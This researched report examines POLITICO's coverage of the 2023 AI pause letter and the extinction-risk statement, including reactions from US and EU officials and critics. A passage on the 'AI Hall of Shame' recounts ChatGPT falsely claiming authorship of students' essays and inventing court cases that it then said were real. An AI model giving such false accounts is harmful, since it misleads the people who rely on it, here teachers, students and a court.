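# POLITICO's coverage of the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction-risk statement

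## The two statements and the newsrooms that covered them

In the spring of 2023, two American nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), each published a warning about advanced artificial intelligence signed by well-known people. FLI's pause letter, published in March, asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. CAIS's extinction statement, published at the end of May, was a single sentence that listed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. POLITICO, a news company mainly for people who work in politics and policy, covered both from its newsrooms in the United States and Europe.

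By then, millions of people had tried ChatGPT, the chatbot made by the San Francisco company OpenAI, and in March OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model. Some people who worried about such systems were concerned about existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Others cared more about present harms, the damage that AI already does through fraud, false information and discrimination. Much of the dispute over both statements was about whether talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms.

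### The pause letter

MIT physicist Max Tegmark leads the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which he founded in 2014 with Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others. FLI's staff wrote the letter. According to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), they consulted the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several other nonprofits, and the other signatories learned of the text only when FLI asked them to sign.

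The central request in the Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was that all AI labs immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium".

Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, noted on the first morning that the request did not define "powerful" or include a method of checking that anyone had stopped. FLI replied in its FAQ two days later that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it did not say what the threshold should be.

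The pause FLI proposed would have left most AI work alone. Companies could have kept selling and improving their existing products, and researchers could have continued nearly everything else. FLI also wanted more work on making existing systems accurate, transparent and safe. The pause was aimed at what FLI called "a very small pool of actors", the few developers able to train anything larger than GPT-4. They would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols with independent experts, and outside auditors would oversee the work. A news story that presents the letter as a call to halt AI research is therefore inaccurate.

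For a political newsroom the more useful part came near the end, where FLI set out what it wanted from AI policy:

- regulators dedicated to AI;
- tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
- watermarks and other ways to tell real material from synthetic;
- a system of audits and certification;
- legal liability for harm that AI causes;
- public money for technical safety research;
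- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI brings.

FLI admitted that none of this could be done in six months. It hoped the pause would direct political will towards the longer list, and on 12 April it published a separate paper of policy recommendations.

FLI's reasons ranged from a present harm to existential risk. It asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda, whether they should take over even fulfilling jobs, whether people should build minds that might replace them, and whether anyone should risk losing control of civilisation. Its first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the hazards of large language models by the linguist Emily Bender, the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and others. Bender objected to the letter in posts that Kahn quoted. She wrote that the danger had never been AI that is too powerful,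 and pointed instead to concentrated power, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the information and natural environments. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought the letter would fuel hype and make existing harms harder to tackle. FLI answered that it took both kinds of danger seriously and had supported rules against present harms. That is true of its record, but it doesn't fully answer Bender and Narayanan's objection to where the letter would direct attention.

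News stories give different dates and signature counts for the letter, mostly for innocent reasons. The letter is dated 22 March but became public on 28–29 March, earlier than FLI had planned, because someone broke the embargo on social media. Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio founded, dates his signature to 29 March in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer*. Some people added the names of others who had never signed, and FLI had to tighten its checks. Kahn reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Bengio, and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. By 31 March, Akhil (2023) was reporting more than 30,000 in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*. FLI's page listed 31,810 in August 2026, so if the two figures measure the same thing, nearly everyone who signed did so within days of the letter's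 release.

The leading labs did not agree to the pause. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Kahn published, and a spokesperson for Anthropic, a lab founded by former OpenAI staff, welcomed the debate but did not offer to stop any work. Lawmakers and officials responded over the following weeks.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit directed by Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher. It does research, tries to bring more people into AI safety, and campaigns. On 30 May 2023, as American and European officials gathered in Sweden for the Trade and Technology Council, it published the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement says "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and names pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. It did not call for a pause or propose a law.

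*A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the extinction-risk statement. Three of them ran the leading AI labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. The two had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta. LeCun did not sign, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointedly mentioned that no leader from Meta had. Signatories from outside computing included the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. CAIS's page now also lists Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of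 Representatives. CAIS confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which avoided the false names that had embarrassed FLI.

Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was only 22 words long because he wanted to unite experts who shared a general fear but disagreed about the particular dangers and about what to do. He said a list of thirty interventions "dilutes the message". He gave a more tactical reason to Meyer (2023) in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, which was that people object to small details in longer texts. CAIS also wanted the signatures to show other experts that colleagues shared their fears, because Hendrycks thought many researchers held such fears privately and assumed few others agreed. CAIS first showed the sentence to a few prominent scientists, including Hinton, and it then spread to the labs, where some employees signed it.

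The method worked, but it had a drawback. A signature on the extinction statement shows that the signatory took the risk seriously, but almost nothing about what he or she wanted done.

The difference in what the two statements demanded largely explains who signed each. FLI's pause letter made a specific demand of a few companies, and few people at those companies signed it. The heads of three of them signed the CAIS statement, which demanded nothing. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer observed that a 22-word statement hardly contains more nuance, and suggested that the lack of detail was the attraction, since the statement talked up the technology's power while leaving the companies free to do as they liked.

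That suspicion is fair but probably too simple. In the same month, Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that AI needed government regulation. Roose reported that he also supported licences for makers of the largest models and, with two colleagues, had proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. But he had not endorsed FLI's proposal to stop training.

The two groups of signatories only partly overlapped. Bengio, Russell and Mostaque signed both texts, while Musk and Wozniak signed only the pause letter. Altman signed only the extinction-risk statement, so a reporter who counts him among "the tech leaders who want a pause" in June 2023 is confusing the two campaigns.

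Existing harms were contentious again. The 22-word statement does not mention them, though in the CAIS press release Hendrycks called misinformation and malicious use immediate risks that the world had to address at the same time. Meyer was unconvinced, and worried more that AI would slowly weaken society, as social media had.

### POLITICO and its readers

POLITICO began in Washington in 2007 and opened its European edition, based in Brussels, in April 2015. The fullest public figures for its size date from 2022, the year before the two statements. POLITICO's "About" page that July listed 700 people at the North American company, more than half of them editorial staff. POLITICO Europe reported 100 journalists that June, with offices in Brussels, London, Berlin and Paris. The German publisher Axel Springer has owned the whole company since October 2021. Axel Springer's chief executive, Mathias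 Döpfner, expects POLITICO's staff to respect the group's principles, which include support for a free-market economy and for the alliance between Europe and the United States. These principles offer little guidance on how a reporter should treat a letter on AI training runs. MediaPost's *'Politico' Powerhouse* reported the appointment of Jonathan Greenberger to succeed John Harris as global editor-in-chief from May 2026.

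POLITICO said on the same 2022 page, "We inform the powerful", meaning mainly people with a political, professional or financial stake in policy. In Europe that summer, its morning newsletter Brussels Playbook had over 115,000 subscribers, and more than 1,050 organisations in 33 countries paid for its professional service. These readers want to know how a warning about AI will affect a bill, a budget or an agency. POLITICO is therefore likely to give more room to a senator's or a commissioner's reaction than to the technical case for or against existential risk, and it would be odd to fault a political newsroom for that alone.

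In Brussels, reporters could connect the story to an existing bill, the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter duties for riskier uses of artificial intelligence and was still under negotiation in spring 2023. The bill has since become law. Hendrix (2026) noted in *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack* that from 2 August 2026 the European Commission can fine AI providers, demand the removal of models and evaluate systemic risks.

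FLI was a party to that negotiation as well as a source of news. It was registered as an EU lobbyist and had argued that developers of general-purpose AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, should meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. In the newsletter that promoted the pause letter, Akhil also mentioned that POLITICO had interviewed FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel, about subjects including AI hype and the AI Act, so POLITICO's reporters already knew the institute when its letter became famous.

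### Open articles, free newsletters and the paywall

Anyone can read the ordinary articles on POLITICO's American and European websites. POLITICO also publishes free newsletters, which are looser in form, and two of them matter most for this subject. Digital Future Daily, from the US newsroom, covers how new technology affects politics and power. It was the project of Stephen Heuser, then editor of POLITICO's magazine, according to an internal memo that Talking Biz News published. On Fridays it ran an interview under the title "The Future in 5 Questions". MIT has reprinted one from June 2023, *5 Questions for Neil Thompson* (Chatterjee, 2023), with a scholar of computing and the economy. The other newsletter, *Digital Bridge*, was a weekly from the European operation, written by the reporter Mark Scott. It described its intended audience as "global technology elites and political influencers".

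POLITICO Pro sells policy news, documents and tracking tools to lobbyists, companies and government offices for between the high four figures and the high six figures in dollars a year. By 2025, Morning Tech, a daily bulletin on technology policy, went out from Pro's mail system, but it is less clear on what terms people could read it in spring 2023. A typical issue is dense with detail that only a specialist would want. *For Saudi Arabia, data centers are the new oil* (Miller, 2025) covers chip exports, then a leaked draft of a presidential order against state AI laws, then a bill on platforms' liability for their algorithms. An industry group's campaign against a bill on app stores sponsored the issue.

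A large part of what POLITICO wrote about the two statements may be available only to Pro subscribers, which limits what an outsider can check. POLITICO tells prospective subscribers that Pro has "more than 3x the content" of its open American site, but that figure comes from marketing written well after 2023 and can't be applied exactly to two weeks of AI news. The subscriber-only coverage probably has more of the quick reactions from congressional offices and agencies, because that is what Pro's customers pay for.

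Some subscriber material becomes public because people repost coverage they appear in. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, put a forwarded copy of Miller's issue on its website, and the issue reports on a letter the group had signed. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office reposted an item from POLITICO's *Morning Tech* (2025) about letters she had sent to technology executives. Copies of free newsletters also survive elsewhere. A blog reproduces part of Robertson (2023), the Digital Future Daily for the day after the extinction statement, in *The expanding AI hall of shame*. Such copies are good leads, but POLITICO's own page is a better source for the wording. A lawmaker's absence from the open articles is weak evidence that POLITICO never asked them.

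## March and April 2023: reactions to the call for a pause

POLITICO's American and European sites were closed to automated research, so we couldn't read any of its own articles on the pause letter from the five weeks after FLI published it. We therefore can't tell how much POLITICO published, what angle it took or whom it quoted. The statements below come from official transcripts, the European lawmakers' own text and other news outlets. POLITICO may have carried any of them, but we credit each quotation to the outlet or document where we found it.

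FLI's newsletter, a second-hand source for POLITICO's work, mentions the outlet's interview with FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel. Akhil listed it separately from the press coverage of the letter, for which the newsletter named the Financial Times, Wired and The New York Times. Brakel also talked about autonomous weapons, climate and race dynamics, so the interview may have had little to do with the pause, or may even have taken place before the letter came out.

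### Washington

Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was interviewed at an Axios conference as news of the letter spread. She said she had heard a lot of talk about pulling the plug, but "I'm not sure there is a single plug." Axios (2023) printed the remark in its Login newsletter on 30 March. The remark is plainly right about AI in general, since thousands of companies and universities work on it, but it is a weaker answer to FLI, which had asked only a few developers to pause.

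That same Thursday, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised the letter in the White House briefing room. According to the transcript kept by the American Presidency Project, he told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that a thousand of the world's smartest people wanted the administration to regulate AI, and asked whether it would. She replied that the administration had already addressed a number of the letter's concerns in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October. She said she had nothing to announce but that "a comprehensive process" was in place, a phrase she used five times in a few minutes.

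Doocy then read a prediction that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked Jean-Pierre if she agreed that this did not sound good. Reporters laughed, and she thanked him for the drama. Doocy attributed the prediction, which was not FLI's, to an expert at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identified the expert as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had complained in an op-ed that a six-month pause was far too little. Jean-Pierre's office referred Fox's further questions to the National Security Council, which had not commented more than 24 hours later.

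The Blueprint was a slightly odd answer to a question about a pause, because it mostly concerns how organisations use AI on the public. Its five principles, which have no legal force, cover safe and effective systems, discrimination by algorithms, data privacy, notice to the people affected, and the option of dealing with a human instead. On 4 April, in the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), Jean-Pierre previewed a presidential meeting on AI. She said Biden believed that technology companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them, and that he would again ask Congress for a privacy law. Nothing the White House asked for in those two briefings would have required a company to stop training larger models.

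TechTarget's *Effort to pause AI development lands with thud in Washington* reported that members of Congress had generally not acknowledged the letter. It gave the example of Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat who had chaired a Senate hearing on AI that month but had not issued a statement or tweeted about the letter. Members said more when reporters asked them, and most of the congressional quotations from that week come from Fox News, which interviewed members of both chambers.

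Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who led the Senate's AI caucus, opposed the pause because of China. In Fox News' *Elon Musk, tech leaders call for major halt to AI systems*, he said that unless the Chinese Communist Party could show it was stopping too, the United States might fall six months to a year behind. He called the signatories "really bright people" and wanted to hear what they hoped to achieve in six months. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, argued that an arbitrary halt would restrain only scrupulous people, since adversaries and profiteers would carry on.

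Others sounded more sympathetic. Michael Bennet, a Democratic senator from Colorado, told Fox News that when leading voices in technology sound the alarm, "we should be cautious". JD Vance, then a new Republican senator from Ohio and later vice president, was inclined to agree with Musk and Wozniak because he thought they knew the industry better than anybody. Neither senator endorsed a six-month pause. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican in the House, came closest when he told Fox News that Musk wanted to put the brakes on "and I agree with it".

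Republicans were on both sides, so party doesn't explain these answers. Not everyone accepted the question. Victoria Spartz of Indiana cared less about Musk's opinion than about who owns Americans' data, and Marcus Molinaro of New York wanted guardrails for privacy and safety. In the Senate, Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming found the new systems impressive and open to misuse, while Lindsey Graham of South Carolina admitted to Fox News that he was "not very" familiar with the technology. A newsroom could have used this material to write an honest story about a divided Congress, but a story about a Congress that had barely started to think about the subject would have been just as honest and probably closer to the truth.

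Rounds later raised the letter at a Senate Armed Services hearing on military uses of AI, where the witnesses were executives from the defence contractors Palantir and Shift5 and the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. One account was titled *Even The Politicians Thought the Open Letter Made No Sense*. However, the hearing was about how the Pentagon can make better use of AI, so it was unlikely to produce support for a pause in training.

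### Brussels

European lawmakers responded more slowly and deliberately. On 17 April, nearly three weeks after the letter became public, twelve members of the European Parliament published *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). Despite the title, they spoke only for themselves, but they were the people who mattered most for the AI Act. Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, and Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, were its co-rapporteurs, the members who steer a bill through the Parliament. The other ten were negotiating it for their political groups or had written other committees' opinions on it. The twelve came from five groups, ranging from the Greens to the nationalist right.

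Their view of FLI's letter fits in two sentences. They shared some of its concerns and disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", but they agreed with its core message, which they took to be that powerful AI needed "significant political attention". FLI had described its own message differently. In the newsletter that announced the letter, Akhil wrote that the key point was that "Our societies need time to adapt", hence the pause. The lawmakers mentioned FLI's call for a moratorium and then asked for other things:

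- a set of rules in the AI Act written specifically for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which companies build products such as ChatGPT;
- a global summit, convened by Biden and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to agree on preliminary principles for very powerful AI;
- an agenda for that summit from the next Trade and Technology Council, which turned out to be the meeting in Sweden at the end of May;
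- restraint from other countries, including undemocratic ones;
- more openness from AI companies towards regulators, and assurance that they could keep control of what they were building.

Tudorache was blunter when speaking for himself. Fox News quoted him as saying that the call for a pause, "although unnecessarily alarmist", was another signal that the subject needed serious political attention. He was using the letter to press for a law he was already writing, and an article that quoted only half of his sentence would make him look like either a skeptic or an ally of FLI.

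The timing helps to explain this. The Commission had designed the AI Act around particular risky uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, and that design doesn't suit a model that can do almost anything. Technology companies were lobbying to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act, according to a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that FLI's newsletter had recommended. Reuters' *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023) reported that the committee debating the bill hoped to agree on a common position by 26 April, nine days later. A public warning signed by Bengio and Musk was useful to negotiators who wanted the Act to cover foundation models.

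Reuters quoted the lawmakers as seeing a need for significant political "action", but the published text of their letter says "attention", a weaker word. Fox News overstated the letter, which came from twelve parliamentarians, by opening its story with the claim that the European Union had broken with other Western governments and was looking to convene a summit. The Commission had not agreed to anything, and von der Leyen's spokesperson did not immediately respond when Reuters asked.

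### The skeptics' arguments and FLI's replies

A day after the letter became news, Meyer (2023) observed in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* that it had set off a great deal of commentary, much of it critical. Some critics wanted AI companies left alone to build, while others had been asking for tighter control of those companies for years. FLI answered most of their arguments in the FAQ it published on 31 March.

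The Center for Data Innovation made the argument about China most directly, warning the United States against "hitting pause on the technology, and allowing China to gain an advantage". The center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that technology companies help fund. *Elon Musk and Over 1,100 Others Say AI Race Is 'Dangerous'* (2023), a news item on ITIF's own site, describes the center as an industry group backed by Cisco, eBay and Google. Google was one of the few companies that a pause might have stopped, so its backing is relevant, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

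The Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by launching a system that may be uncontrollable. The first argument assumes the pause would end after six months. But FLI had asked for at least six months, and it also wanted powerful systems developed only once people were confident that the risks were manageable, which could take years. Rounds's guess of up to a year's disadvantage was therefore reasonable. China was, however, moving to regulate its own companies. Reuters reported that its internet regulator had drafted rules in April under which firms would have to submit security assessments before offering generative AI to the public. But a security assessment does not stop training, and Rounds wanted evidence that China would stop too.

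Many people doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, complained to Axios that the letter contained "no literal proposals". Andrew Ng, a veteran AI researcher, tweeted that there was no realistic way to stop every team from scaling up language models unless governments stepped in. He thought that would be worse, because having governments halt a technology they did not understand was anti-competitive and set a terrible precedent. Ng thus conceded that governments could enforce a pause, although he is usually grouped with those who said it couldn't be done. FLI had itself asked for a government moratorium if the labs would not act. He and FLI disagreed about whether governments should have that power over a new technology.

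The Future of Life Institute (FLI) suggested a limit on computing power, which helps define a pause, and proposed tracking large pools of computing hardware, which would help detect violations. It also thought the labs would privately welcome a pause, since each felt pressure to keep going as long as the others did, and a joint public promise would relieve them all. As a precedent, FLI cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together from different organisms, drew up rules for the field. Asilomar shows that researchers can restrain themselves, but it is weaker evidence that companies with investors and rivals would do the same. In its FAQ, FLI did not say who would inspect the labs or what would happen to one that cheated. The problem was still open three years later. In July 2026, employees of the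 leading labs asked Washington for tools to slow AI if necessary, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). In August, Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had urged the companies' chiefs to stop voluntarily.

The complaint about hype came from people who otherwise disagreed. Bender, a co-author of *Stochastic Parrots*, called the letter "dripping with #AIHype". Daniel Castro, who directed the Center for Data Innovation, said that "Skynet is not on the horizon", a reference to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. His colleague Hodan Omaar told TechTarget that FLI's scenarios were far removed from the practical realities of large language models. But Castro went on to praise the economic benefits of AI, while Bender thought that exaggerating what these systems can do helps the companies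 that sell them and hides the harm the systems already do to people. Calling both of them "skeptics" without explanation would obscure that they wanted nearly opposite policies.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave an unusually candid answer. It assumed that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that rivals people at almost any task, was possible and might come sooner than many expected, but added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this." Even then, it argued, systems were growing more powerful, whatever one called them, and people could already misuse them. Its evidence of misuse was less well chosen. It cited a 2022 experiment in which researchers got a model built for finding medicines to design chemical weapons instead. That is alarming, but a pause on training systems larger than GPT-4 would not have affected such a specialised tool. Akhil told the same story in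 FLI's newsletter and called the 40,000 substances "pathogens", although the one named there, VX, is a nerve agent. Errors like this help critics who think an organisation is exaggerating.

Critics also said the letter distracted people from more useful work, though they disagreed about what that work was. Bender and those who shared her view wanted the focus to be on present harms. Omaar worried that policymakers would discuss how to stop AI instead of how to make it safe. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, accepted that the letter was meant as an alarm bell, but told TechTarget that governments needed to upgrade efforts already under way, such as the AI Act, and did not need a whole new regime. In TUM's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023), Urs Gasser, who studies technology governance at the Technical University of Munich, said the letter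 drew attention away from important questions, and he proposed an inspection agency for AI. IAPP's *A view from DC* found a similar lack of enthusiasm for the letter among people who had urged caution about AI long before it was fashionable.

Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported on 31 March that four researchers had expressed concern after FLI cited their work in support of the pause. Reuters later corrected the story to say that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI, not the primary one.

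The Future of Life Institute replied to the charge of distraction that the two sets of problems "are not mutually exclusive challenges", and pointed to measures it had supported, including the AI Act, a federal framework for managing AI risks and action by the Federal Trade Commission against misleading claims about AI. It also thought the letter was already helping, noting that UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, had used the letter to press governments for faster progress on the agency's AI ethics principles.

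The first month's official reactions give FLI some support here. If talk of extinction had been crowding out present harms, one would expect officials to have started talking about extinction, but hardly any did. Jean-Pierre answered with a document about discrimination and privacy, Spartz and Molinaro talked about personal data, and the European lawmakers added rules for foundation models to a bill that kept its existing protections. A month is a short time, and Bender was also worried about where money and research would go over the years. But when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT that spring, Fox News reported that its reasons were privacy and data protection.

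## May and June 2023: reporting the extinction warning

By the time CAIS published its extinction statement on 30 May, POLITICO's newsletters had been reporting frightening talk about AI for two weeks, some of it from members of Congress. The newsletters' text survives on a blog that received them by email.

### The fortnight before

On 16 May, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee, "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." Good Morning America (2023) quoted the line, but POLITICO's Digital Future Daily of 18 May did not. Robertson (2023), in *The one big problem Washington faces on AI*, was more interested in whether Congress had picked the right problem. He thought lawmakers were discussing a new technology in terms they had used in their fights about social media.

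Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told him that people were "borrowing mental models from data privacy debates from five years ago". Hammond had recently argued in POLITICO Magazine for guardrails around artificial general intelligence, so POLITICO had already published an argument about existential risk before CAIS's statement appeared. Hammond also pointed out how little Altman had asked for. Altman wanted federal licences only for extremely sophisticated autonomous agents, or for AI that could design a new pathogen.

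Robertson's other sources discussed more ordinary regulation. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, praised a bill from Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch to create an agency for digital platforms. He wanted companies to have a "duty of care", a responsibility to identify and reduce the harm their products might do. But Robertson noted that a company can only guard against harm it can foresee, and AI developers often can't explain what happens inside their own systems. Neil Chilson of Stand Together, one of the "more libertarian-minded thinkers" in the piece, was "puzzled by what problem people are trying to solve" and worried about losing ground to China.

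Hodan Omaar, a critic of the pause letter, also appeared and argued that existing regulators should each handle AI in their own field. Robertson accurately described her employer, the Center for Data Innovation, as "nonpartisan", but mentioning its industry backing would have been more informative.

*AI vs. Nukes* (Berg and Chatterjee, 2023), published a week later, was darker in tone. It featured an interview with Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee who had just published a warning about military AI in the Boston Globe. Moulton compared the threat directly to nuclear weapons, which his interviewer had not heard another lawmaker do. Five days later, hundreds of AI executives and researchers signed a one-sentence statement that mentioned both AI and nuclear war.

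The headline quoted Moulton as saying "This is much more dangerous". He seems to have meant that an arms race without arms control is more dangerous, though the headline alone suggests that AI is worse than nuclear weapons. In the interview, he says the line just after recalling that the scientists who built those weapons led a huge effort to limit them, and adding that he has seen nothing comparable for AI. He then turns to China's spending and to Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever wins the AI race will control the world.

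Moulton was talking about military uses of AI rather than AI escaping human control. He thought the United States could more or less build autonomous drones already, and he talked about robots replacing infantry in five or ten years. He wanted a "Geneva Convention on AI" and thought it plausible, since hostile powers had signed nuclear agreements during the Cold War. But he also wanted the Pentagon to move faster on AI. He said it was spending half as large a share of its budget on AI as China was, and was deleting useful sensor data because it had nowhere to store it. Berg and Chatterjee gave the Pentagon's side in their introduction, writing that it had recently updated its directive on autonomous weapons and that officials had repeatedly promised to keep a "human in the loop".

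Moulton's wish for a treaty is in tension with his wish for speed, and POLITICO's next use of the interview included only the wish for speed. *The Pentagon's endless struggle with AI* (2023), a June newsletter with an extract from a longer story by Mohar Chatterjee, discussed how to keep up with Russia and China and cited Moulton's complaint that the military was "way behind." The extract covers the Pentagon's request for $1.8 billion for AI research, in a budget of nearly $900 billion, and a proposed office for autonomous systems, but it does not mention a Geneva Convention.

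*The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels* (Volpicelli, 2023) described five members of the activist group Pause AI protesting outside Microsoft's Brussels lobbying office on 23 May. One had a placard that read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable". The surviving copy doesn't name its publisher, but Gian Volpicelli was a POLITICO reporter, and the activist newsletter *Update from Campaign for AI Safety* credited POLITICO Pro with covering the protest.

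Volpicelli called the demonstration "puny" but reported the group's demands fairly. The group wanted companies to stop releasing ever more powerful systems and governments to sign an AI treaty. He noted that both ideas had influential supporters, citing the pause letter and the European lawmakers' call for a summit. Joep Meindertsma, the 31-year-old Dutch software executive who had founded Pause AI a month earlier, had arranged to meet a European Commission official that day, but the meeting was postponed. His group had about 140 members on its chat server.

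### The White House declines to say

On 30 May, West Wing Playbook, POLITICO's newsletter about the Biden White House, turned the warning into a joke. *AI will kill us all — the WH press shop first* (Stokols and Egan, 2023) printed CAIS's sentence in full and reported the White House's response. Press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre would not say whether President Biden believed that mismanaged AI could lead to extinction. She said only that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that the administration took reducing its risks seriously.

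Most of the item was about deepfakes. The week before, a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon had spread online, and Kayla Tausche of CNBC had gone to the White House press office to ask about it. Olivia Dalton, the deputy press secretary, checked with the Pentagon and the National Security Council and told her there seemed to have been no bombing. Dalton added, with visible frustration, that she was getting such questions every day. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor who had spoken to a group of Biden's science advisers, was less worried about any single fake than about volume, since AI could make a cause appear to have mass public support when it did not.

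Stokols and Egan made two minor errors, neither of which affects what they reported about the extinction statement. They put the market's brief fall at 0.3 percent, or $500 billion, which would make the S&P 500 companies worth about $167 trillion, more than all the listed shares in the world. They also wrote that the White House had just begun working towards an AI bill of rights, although it had already published its Blueprint for one.

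### "Already here"

The next day's Digital Future Daily mentioned the extinction statement in a single clause. Robertson listed it among "the headline news", beside Altman's testimony, as an open letter that equated AI's risks with those of "pandemics and nuclear war". The clause omitted CAIS, the signatories and the word "extinction". He then turned to an "AI Hall of Shame", a set of odd and embarrassing incidents that he considered just as important, arranged by how much was at stake.

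In the first, Jared Mumm, who taught animal science at Texas A&M University at Commerce, asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' essays. ChatGPT answered that it had, and Mumm told the class that their grades would be "incomplete", which put their diplomas in doubt. One student used the timestamps in Google Docs to prove that she had written her own. The university later cleared several students, and one admitted to using ChatGPT.

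In the second, Steven Schwartz, a lawyer suing the airline Avianca for an injured client, filed a ten-page brief in federal court that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". He said he had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. The judge called him to a hearing on 8 June to discuss sanctions. Robertson credited The New York Times for the story.

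The fake Pentagon explosion was at the top of the ladder. An account with more than 300,000 followers spread it, the stock market dipped, and Twitter responded by extending its crowd-sourced fact-checks to images. Robertson called the fake a video, though the caption at the top of his newsletter correctly called it an image.

He relied on Louis Rosenberg for the argument that connected these. Rosenberg, a computer scientist, had published a paper that year on conversational AI as a threat to "epistemic agency", roughly people's control over their own beliefs. Rosenberg told him there were "equally dangerous problems that are far less speculative because they are already here". He said a few people in control of existing systems could cause havoc without a sentient machine.

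The three incidents are good evidence that the dangers are "already here", but poor evidence that they are "equally dangerous". In each case somebody trusted a chatbot or a picture too much, and a fairly ordinary check caught the mistake, whether through a document's history, the court or the local fire department. Robertson could have made a stronger case with the blackmail, propaganda and targeted fraud described in a 2022 Department of Homeland Security memo, which he mentioned only in passing.

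Rosenberg disputed which danger should come first, but he did not tell Robertson that AI was safe or that extinction was impossible. He praised the EU's AI Act as "a good step towards controlling many of the risks" and thought it would be useful where institutions let AI influence parole, hiring or lending. But he said it needed to "look a little further ahead", because within a year everyone would be talking to AI systems regularly and nobody was ready for the dangers of that. His own main worry was therefore also partly a forecast, though for a much nearer date than most forecasts of extinction.

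Robertson's two newsletters seem inconsistent. On 18 May he suggested that Congress was stuck on today's problems, and on 31 May he turned his readers' attention back to them. This is most likely because a newsletter writer looks for what the week's headlines have missed. Anyone who read only the second issue would misunderstand how Digital Future Daily treated the longer-term risks.

### A two-page note in Luleå

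The 31 May issue also summarised POLITICO's reporting from the Trade and Technology Council, which had just met in Luleå, Sweden. Chatterjee, Volpicelli and Mark Scott called the transatlantic plan on AI a "rough draft, at best". Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's executive vice president for digital policy, told them that the proposed voluntary code of conduct for AI was so far a two-page note, which she had handed to Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary.

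Vestager wanted a voluntary code because she expected the AI Act to take effect in two and a half to three years at best, which she called "obviously way too late", Blenkinsop reported from Luleå for Reuters in *EU tech chief calls for voluntary AI code of conduct within months*. According to Inside Privacy's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023), the code was meant to set non-binding standards on matters such as risk audits and transparency. The EU and US would then present it to G7 leaders and invite companies to sign up.

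POLITICO's team judged that divisions in the U.S. Congress made any AI-specific law unlikely before the 2024 election. Congress did not pass a general AI law before then.

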